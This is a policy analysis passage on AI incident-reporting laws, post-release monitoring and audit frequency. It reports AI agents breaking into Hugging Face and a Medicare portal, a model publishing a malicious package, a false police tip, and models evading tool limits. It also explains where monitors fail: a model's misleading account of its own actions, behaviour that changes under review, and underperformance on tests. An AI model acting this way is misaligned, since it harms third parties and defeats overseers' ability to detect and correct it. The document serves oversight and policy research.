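
All three states use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

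California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These definitions leave out many of the events that worry auditors. Theft of a model's weights doesn't count unless somebody is hurt. An agent's attack on another company, such as the one on Hugging Face, counts only if it leads to catastrophe, death or injury, or involves the kind of deception described in the fourth definition. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The narrow definitions spare the states many minor reports, but they also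 mean an auditor can't treat an empty incident record as evidence that nothing went wrong.

### The EU's Act and Code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one and comes with no revenue test, so the Act could cover the record-setting Claude models that the state laws miss. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

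Under the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. The EU AI Act itself does not require an outside evaluator. The chapter names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

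One of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests and have no known difference likely to increase the risk. This saves evaluators from repeating their work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison, and a model that recognises tests or underperforms on them could qualify when it shouldn't.

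The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic, given how few organisations can do the work, but it also weakens developers' incentive to offer enough pay or good enough terms to attract evaluators.

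After release, signatories monitor their models and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, including ones with few safeguards. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. The Code also contains a fixed cycle of documents:

- The developer completes its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and assesses at least once every 12 months whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is following it.
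- It gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a Model Report by the time of release. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none. In some circumstances the developer can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.
- It updates the report when something undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. For its most capable models it does so at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

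The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

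An outside evaluator under the Code examines the model and usually has to finish before release. The full results go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Illinois act instead has an auditor examine the company annually, regardless of when it releases models, and the public can read a redacted report. A developer subject to both would have outsiders examining its models and its conduct, but nothing requires the evaluators and auditors to share their findings with each other.

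Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so the developer would not choose its own evaluators. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, roughly two hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois or New York.

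### Federal testing by invitation

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It instructs officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models.

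Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. These partners would use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers could get similar tools. Public release may come later still, so the wording is narrower than the review before release that news reports often describe. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

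Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and presented it to companies three days later, according to Semafor. The White House decided not to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune, and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The best public account of its contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on sources briefed on White House meetings. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.

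The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a test before release is the last chance to act on a problem with these models. The state laws make no exception for open models, and the EU Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system despite the order's wording. A company that wants government contracts, or just good relations with the White House, may find it hard to refuse. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently did not stop OpenAI from giving Britain's AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

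Federal testing is not a full audit, because the government examines only one kind of capability, outsiders can't see the criteria, and nobody has to publish the findings. It may still be technically excellent, since the National Security Agency has expertise and classified knowledge that private auditors lack.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the president's preferred term for AI. (The White House's later statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

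1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

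This resembles how large companies organise their financial controls. On paper, the third layer is more demanding than the Illinois audit, because the auditor has to judge whether the controls are effective, not just whether the company followed its own framework. It also applies during training, when outsiders have rarely had any role.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, and that by January 31, 2027, they would have minimum internal standards in place. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

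The auditor's role has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors models continuously is partly operating the controls and would be badly placed to judge them. A company could also satisfy the December wording by contracting for occasional model tests. The published accounts of the accord mention no minimum level of access and no duty to publish the auditor's report.

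Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord contains no penalties, although the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Its main advantage is speed, because the companies are due to have auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins. If those auditors also meet the Illinois rules on competence and financial interests, the companies could use that year to practice for the Illinois audits.

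### Federal proposals

Congress could replace much of this system. The FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act were still proposals in December 2026. So was a bill that Anthropic had circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite that wording.

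The effect on existing audits would depend on that wording. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it. Both California's and New York's acts let the state accept reports under an equivalent federal incident system in place of its own. Illinois is stricter, accepting federal compliance as a substitute only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. A federal law with weak audits would not meet that condition, but Congress could still override the Illinois requirement outright.

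### What could delay a release

None of the instruments requires an auditor's approval before a developer releases a model. The Commission has the strongest legal power to stop a release, since it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It would normally use this power after release, because developers don't have to apply for permission to release a model. A signatory to the Code commits not to release a model while its own assessment finds the risk unacceptable, and outside evaluators can influence that assessment.

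New York and Illinois require disclosure statements before release, but a company can meet this requirement with paperwork alone. In all three states, once the framework duty is in force, a developer that ignored its own framework's rule against releasing a dangerous model would face a civil penalty, but the statutes do not provide for an order to withdraw the model in that case.

Federal access could add up to 30 days to a company's schedule if the company waits for the results, but it need not add any if the government tests the model at the same time as the developer and other outsiders. The accord contains no waiting period, so in practice the decision to wait rests mostly with the developer, although an external auditor who reported a serious failure to the board committee might persuade the committee to delay a release.

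### One model, released in March 2027

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in revenue has signed both the accord and the Code. It trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in the United States and the EU on Monday, March 15, 2027. It accepts federal testing and gives the model to trusted partners on March 1. It also had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would exceed 10^25 operations, which would probably have been before training began.

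| Date | What falls due | Instrument | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce the plan for controls | Accord | Pledge |
| January 1, 2027 | Have disclosure statements on file in both states | New York, Illinois | Duty |
| January 30 | Federal access can begin | Executive order | Voluntary |
| January 31 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to hold the board committee's meeting | Accord | Pledge |
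| February 15 | Start outside evaluation, to allow 20 business days before release | EU Code | Commitment by signatories |
| March 1 | Have the safety framework complete | EU Code | Commitment by signatories |
| March 15 | Publish the report on the model | California, New York, Illinois | Duty |
| March 15 | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version | EU Code | Commitment by signatories |
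| About April 1, then quarterly | Send summaries of risk from internal use | New York, Illinois | Duty, unless another schedule applies |
| September 15 | Update the Model Report, unless an exception applies | EU Code | Commitment by signatories |
| January 1, 2028 | Publish a framework that meets the Illinois rules and renew the disclosure statement | Illinois | Duty |
| During 2028 | Hire the independent auditor | Illinois | Duty |
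| March 15, 2028 | Finish reassessing the framework | EU Code | Commitment by signatories |
| 30 days after receiving the audit report | Publish the summary and redacted report | Illinois | Duty |

Some dates depend on the company's history. California's summaries of internal risk follow a schedule that began in 2026, and a company with older models on the EU market would have to reassess its framework sooner. The Illinois report on the model is due in March 2027 because the act sets no later starting date for it, even though the framework it refers to isn't required there until 2028.

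The busiest period is the month before release, when federal officials and outside evaluators may be testing the model while the company finishes several documents. If the company had found no evaluators by early January, it would have to open a public call by January 18 to leave 20 business days for applications and another 20 for testing. A substantial change to the model later would require new state reports and could require a new Model Report before customers received the change.

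Now suppose the company discovers on Tuesday, May 4, that a thief has copied the model's weights, but nobody has been hurt. The Code requires it to send the AI Office a first report by May 9. The company has no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois.

The deadlines are almost reversed if the company instead has good reason to believe, at nine that morning, that the model deceived staff to switch off its monitoring and that this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The company must then report to New York and Illinois by nine on Friday morning, and to California by May 19. The EU deadlines apply only if this is also a serious incident, for instance because the model copied its own weights out of the company.

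## Monitoring models after release

Most legal deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it, so they don't speed up discovery. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly took weeks or months to notice what their models had done to other organisations.

A developer has six main ways to learn about a model already in use. It can screen the model's use automatically, investigate suspicious accounts, repeat its tests, collect reports from users and outside researchers, study incident reports, and check that the model in service is still the one auditors examined. This information protects people only if someone uses it to block an action, close an account, change a safeguard, withdraw the model or order a new assessment.

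### Automated screening

Automated screening uses a classifier, a program that is often itself a small AI model, to score each request, answer or action for signs of harm. Live screening happens before an action takes effect. In 2026 Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Offline screening checks stored transcripts afterwards, which is too late to prevent the harm but allows slower methods that consider a whole task.

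Usually only the developer sees the screening results, including the classifier's scores, though a user may notice a refusal. Screening misses kinds of harm the classifier was not built to recognise and requests that look innocent on their own. It also misses everything where the developer has switched it off, as Anthropic had on its contractor platforms.

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents. An offline monitor that examines the model's written reasoning missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The model had repeatedly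 written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that rely on a model's account of its actions are less reliable when that account is mistaken or dishonest.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a harmful event occurs once in a million interactions and the monitor catches half of these events. The probability that a given interaction leads to a catch is

p = 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000,000

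If a developer has probability p of catching a harmful event in each interaction it screens, the probability of catching none in n interactions is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p, the same approximation that applies to a clean test record. If p is about one in two million, the developer has to screen about six million interactions for a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful event.

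If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless interactions, those six million will produce about 6,000 false alarms. The monitor will catch about three of the roughly six harmful events among the six million interactions, so only about one alarm in 2,000 will be real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need about 500 hours to check them all.

A large service reaches six million interactions quickly. Anthropic's contractor platforms alone handled 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or about six million every 15 days. Checking the alarms is harder, so developers often add another stage of automated review. If a slower and more capable model dismisses 99% of the false alarms, staff have 60 to check instead of 6,000. But if it also dismisses 10% of the real alarms, the overall catch rate falls to 45%, and the developer has to screen about 6.7 million interactions for the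 same chance of a catch.

The assumption of one event in a million is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that offline monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two completions per million and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 100 per million. These rates include only what the monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

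In 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models, in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is weak evidence of a high catch rate. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The people who designed this search also knew what the four incidents looked like, which may have made them easier to find.

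The calculation also holds only if the monitor screens every interaction. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. If a monitor catches half of the harmful events it screens but screens only 10% of interactions, it catches 5% overall. The service would then have to handle 60 million interactions, rather than six million, for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Failures can also be related. If a particular wording gets a request past the classifier once, it will probably do so every time, and screening more interactions will not help.

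Monitoring can work much better when developers concentrate it on the riskiest uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. At that rate, a monitor that catches half of such cases would need to check about 27 runs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

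False alarms also harm legitimate users. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for help. Fortune (2026) reported that the models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails, so the defenders switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Investigating accounts

A single conversation often contains too little evidence to act on. Investigators therefore look at everything an account has done and at its links to other accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address. They can then warn the user, restrict or close the account, or tell the police.

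Weak alarms become more useful when investigators combine them. If 0.1% of innocent conversations set off a false alarm, an innocent user with 100 conversations has only about a 0.015% chance of setting off three or more. But this assumes false alarms occur at random. A virologist may set off the same filter every day for good reasons, so a person should review the account before anyone closes it.

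The developer's investigators are usually the only people who see these records. These investigators can lose track of someone who divides a project between several companies' models, opens a new account after a ban, or buys access from a reseller that serves thousands of people through one account. They can also fail to notice misuse. According to The Next Web, the route that let contractors use Anthropic's models without authorisation stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip alerted the company, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

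### Repeating tests on a released model

A developer can run the same tests after every change to a model or its safeguards. If the results get worse, the developer may reverse the change or call for a new assessment.

Small changes are easy to miss. Suppose the failure rate of a safeguard doubles from 1% to 2%. With 1,000 independent prompts in each round of testing, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 20. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

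√(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.54 percentage points

The increase of one point is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly too small to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. With 5,000 prompts, the same increase would be about 4.1 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

Outsiders can repeat tests on the public version of a model and see that its answers have changed, but they cannot tell whether the developer altered the model, its instructions or a filter. Neither they nor the developer will find a problem that their tests do not cover. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It built one after the break-ins, and in that exercise Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for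 the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Reports from users, researchers and developers

Users and outside researchers notice problems that nobody designed a classifier to find. The developer usually sees their reports first and decides whether to fix the problem, investigate further or dismiss the report. The public learns about the problem only if someone publishes it. Such reports rarely reveal deliberate misuse, because people who use a model to help commit a crime have no reason to report it. Their victims may not know whom to contact. For example, Hugging Face realised that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Researchers may also worry that a developer will ban or sue them for probing its model, and Brundage and colleagues propose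 legal protection for researchers who probe models in good faith.

Developers send formal incident reports to a regulator, which can compare companies, warn other potential victims or open an investigation. The regulator learns only about events that the developer has detected and that meet the legal definition of an incident. Other developers cannot learn from the reports unless someone publishes them.

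### Checking that it is still the audited model

During an audit, the auditor can calculate a hash of the model's weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the weights. An auditor who later has access to the developer's servers can calculate the hash again and compare the two. A match confirms that the weights are the same, but the developer may have changed the instructions, tools or filters around them, so the auditor needs a record of those too. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes the hash, so a mismatch does not prove that the model has become more dangerous.

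Without access to the servers, an outsider can only send the same prompts again and compare the answers. This can reveal a large change, but random variation hides small ones. A dishonest developer could also recognise an auditor's account and route its prompts to the audited version. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts.

Brundage and colleagues want automated checks to detect such changes continuously, and deep assessments to cover matters that change more slowly, such as governance. If there were a mismatch, the affected findings would lapse.

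### Copies that the developer cannot monitor

Some customers use a closed model through a cloud company or on servers they control. Depending on the contract, the developer may receive only usage totals, or nothing. The customer then holds any evidence of misuse, but may not have the staff to review it or may not want to report itself. Zero data retention also limits monitoring on the developer's own servers. Live filters can still run, but nobody can search old conversations.

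Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot see what they do with them. Outsiders can still test the original model, study modified versions that people publish, and look for traces of its use in attacks, but they cannot measure how often it causes harm. The developer can use evidence of harm only to change its next release. This lack of oversight also benefits some legitimate users, including Hugging Face's defenders, who needed a model that would not refuse to analyse an attack.

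### Where monitoring failed in 2026

| Incident | Occurred | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems | January | August | By September 9 |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June 19 (Australian time) | By August 12 | September 10 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 |
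| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

All of these incidents happened during the companies' own training, evaluations or internal use, so they are poor evidence of how well developers monitor their customers. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. But a company has more complete records of its own activity than of its customers', and these companies still overlooked serious misbehaviour.

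OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through Artifactory, a service meant to supply software packages, and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation, but those on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, investigators found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

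The agents found another way out within days and broke into Hugging Face's production systems over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted anomaly detection first revealed the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after this disclosure, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. An alert on July 19 about activity inside its own network led OpenAI to its agents. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

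OpenAI's tools had raised alarms, so the main failure was in how people interpreted them. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity, at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although a known incident is easier to catch than a new kind. The rule will also be hard to follow if false alarms are common, because researchers cannot pause their work thousands of times.

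According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, an internal OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

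The whole process took 92 days. OpenAI took at most 54 days to identify the breach and at least 29 more to notify the agency, and the news then took nine days to move through the government. Better screening could have shortened only the first of these periods. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), the company apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

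**The false police tip.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

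ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The company found the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", although the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

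A classifier for dangerous content would probably miss such a message, because a polite offer to help the police looks harmless. To catch it, a monitor would have to check whether the model had permission to contact a real organisation.

Anthropic found the January break-in involving Opus 4.6 while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation. The company's own search had missed it.

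### What outsiders can see, and what would change that

Outsiders can test the public version of a model and search their own logs for signs of an AI attack. But only the developer can routinely see the full range of conversations, the model's raw reasoning, links between accounts, internal use, and what staff did about each alert. Outsiders don't know the total number of incidents or interactions, so they cannot calculate how often harm occurs.

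Developers choose what else to reveal. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency involved, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's statement that the impact was minimal.

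Some outsiders get deeper access by agreement. METR's investigation of the four break-ins will last at least eight weeks. Anthropic is giving METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information with it. This goes well beyond the six days METR's team spent at OpenAI, but METR is still investigating incidents that the company has already found. Evaluators based permanently inside a company could look for new incidents if they had access to live alerts and stored transcripts.

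Governments could also demand more of AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that public bodies should be able to verify companies' claims about risk. The state laws leave a gap here, since neither the Medicare breach nor the false police tip would clearly count as a critical safety incident under them.

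Regulators could learn a lot about a developer's monitoring without reading any conversations. The developer could report what share of use it screens, how many alerts it receives, how many a person reviews, and how long it takes to act. It would also need to report what share of incidents its monitor catches, which can't be calculated from alerts alone because missed incidents don't produce any. An auditor could estimate this share by planting fake incidents. If the monitor caught 50 out of 100, it would probably catch between 40% and 60% of incidents of that kind. The estimate would not apply to kinds of incident the auditor had not thought of.

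### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal problems and relationships, and companies give them trade secrets. Many users would object to a developer's staff reading these conversations, let alone an auditor or a government. Wider access makes leaks more likely, and a government that obtained transcripts to look for weapons plots could later use them to look for critics. Removing names helps only partly, because the details of a conversation can still identify the user.

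Developers already store and screen many conversations. That justifies outside oversight of how they do it, but not giving outsiders copies of every conversation. An auditor could run an approved search on the developer's servers and receive only the number of matches, or see individual conversations only after an alert, with a record kept of who opened them. But an auditor who sees only totals cannot tell whether staff dismissed an alert too quickly.

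Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold the records of the 2026 incidents than to withhold customers' chats, because these records came from the companies' own evaluations and internal work. Some contain private data that the agents took from the systems they entered, but developers can remove that data or let investigators examine it on site.

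## Choosing how often to reassess

Monitoring covers only the harms its designers thought of, so someone has to re-examine the model and the company from time to time. Problems can last for months if reviews are too rare, but auditors may not have time to do very frequent reviews properly.

### Three kinds of cadence

A calendar review happens on a fixed schedule, such as every six months. An event-triggered review follows an event such as a release. In continuous reassessment, software checks the system all the time and alerts someone when a result falls outside an agreed range.

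Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of reassessment on how fast the thing under review changes. Governance, safety culture and security usually change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents happen at identifiable moments, and each would trigger its own review. A deployed model's behaviour and settings can change on any day, so automated monitoring would cover those. The paper adds that the schedule should take into account the size of the risk and the assurance level.

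Governance can change quickly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and the company had revised it four times by July 8. One revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who examined the policy in February and returned a year later would have reviewed all four revisions months late. But Anthropic still listed the July version as current on December 2, so monthly governance reviews would often be wasteful. A yearly review, with an earlier one when the company amends its rules, would fit this pattern better.

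Continuous monitoring is expensive, and it depends on an earlier decision about which models need it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. The company requires it for training and evaluations in which models at the level of Sol or above use tools. On August 7, after determining that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

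### A formula for the interval

Suppose changes that create a new risk happen at random, an average of L times a year. Each causes harm worth h a year until a review finds it and the developer immediately fixes it. Each review costs c and finds every problem.

If reviews happen every T years, they cost c/T a year. A risky change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two reviews, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average and does harm worth hT/2. With L such changes a year, the total yearly cost is

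C(T) = c/T + LhT/2

The cost is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−c/T² + Lh/2 = 0

T = √(2c/(Lh))

These examples use c = $450,000, the midpoint of the estimated cost of an audit at the lowest assurance level, and illustrative values of L and h. For a fast-changing product with 12 risky changes a year, each causing harm at a rate of $5 million a year, the best interval between audits is about 45 days. For a slow-changing product with one risky change a year, causing harm at a rate of $1 million a year, the best interval is about 11 months.

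| Time between reviews | Yearly cost, fast-changing product | Yearly cost, slow-changing product |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | $7.3 million | $3.7 million |
| 3 months | $9.3 million | $1.9 million |
| 6 months | $15.9 million | $1.2 million |
| 1 year | $30.5 million | $0.95 million |

No single interval suits both products, which supports the proposal to vary the interval. Errors in estimating L or h also have a fairly small effect. Because the formula takes a square root, a fourfold error in either changes the interval only by a factor of two, and an interval twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%.

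The formula includes harm to everyone, but a developer may bear only part of that harm. If it bears a tenth and minimises its own costs, it would review the fast-changing product every 141 days instead of every 45. This is a reason not to let developers set the interval alone.

### Where the formula fails

Real reviews miss problems. Suppose each review has an independent probability q of finding a given problem. The problem then survives an average of 1/q − 1 reviews before one finds it, so it lasts for T(1/q − 1/2) instead of T/2. The best interval becomes

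T = √(c/(Lh(1/q − 1/2)))

If reviews catch half of all problems, the interval for the fast-changing product falls from 45 days to 26.

Repeating a review does not help if it always overlooks the same thing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the switched-off biology filters because, as The Next Web reported, it did not cover the contractor platforms. Monthly reports with the same scope would have missed them too. A wider scope, or a reviewer with different assumptions, would have been more useful than a shorter interval.

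The formula also assumes that harm stops when someone finds the problem. A developer cannot recall weights that have been stolen or downloaded, and nobody can undo a death. For these harms, the check has to come before the change. Because h is an average, a yearly chance of one in a thousand of a $5 billion disaster gives the same h as a steady $5 million a year of minor fraud, but many people would want more protection against the disaster.

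A third problem is that developers may know the review dates. A company could loosen a safeguard the day after one review and restore it the day before the next, and the auditor would miss the change however short the interval between reviews.

Surprise reviews make this much harder, but they cost more. If reviews arrive at random with an average gap of T, the average wait from a randomly chosen moment is T, rather than T/2 as on a fixed schedule, because the moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. For the fast-changing product, the best average gap is 32 days, and the yearly cost rises from $7.3 million to $10.4 million. A fixed schedule with some brief, unannounced checks would probably be cheaper.

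Models may also behave differently when they detect a reviewer. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously, although the effects were small on average. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Unannounced sampling therefore seems better for checking whether known safeguards still work than for discovering what a new model might do.

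### Capability growth between reviews

If the capabilities of the best models double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews T months apart. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months toward the end of that period.

| Time between reviews | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 4 months |
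|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |

The current rate is harder to estimate. METR's 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. That gap is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Growth also may not be smooth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies among the limitations of its analysis.

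Growth shortens the best interval if an unnoticed problem does more harm in a more capable model. Suppose each review brings the safeguards up to date, so that harm starts at a rate of h per problem and then grows as h × 2^(t/d), where t is the time since the review. By time t, an average of Lt new problems have accumulated. The yearly cost is then

C(T) = (c + Lh ∫₀ᵀ t × 2^(t/d) dt)/T

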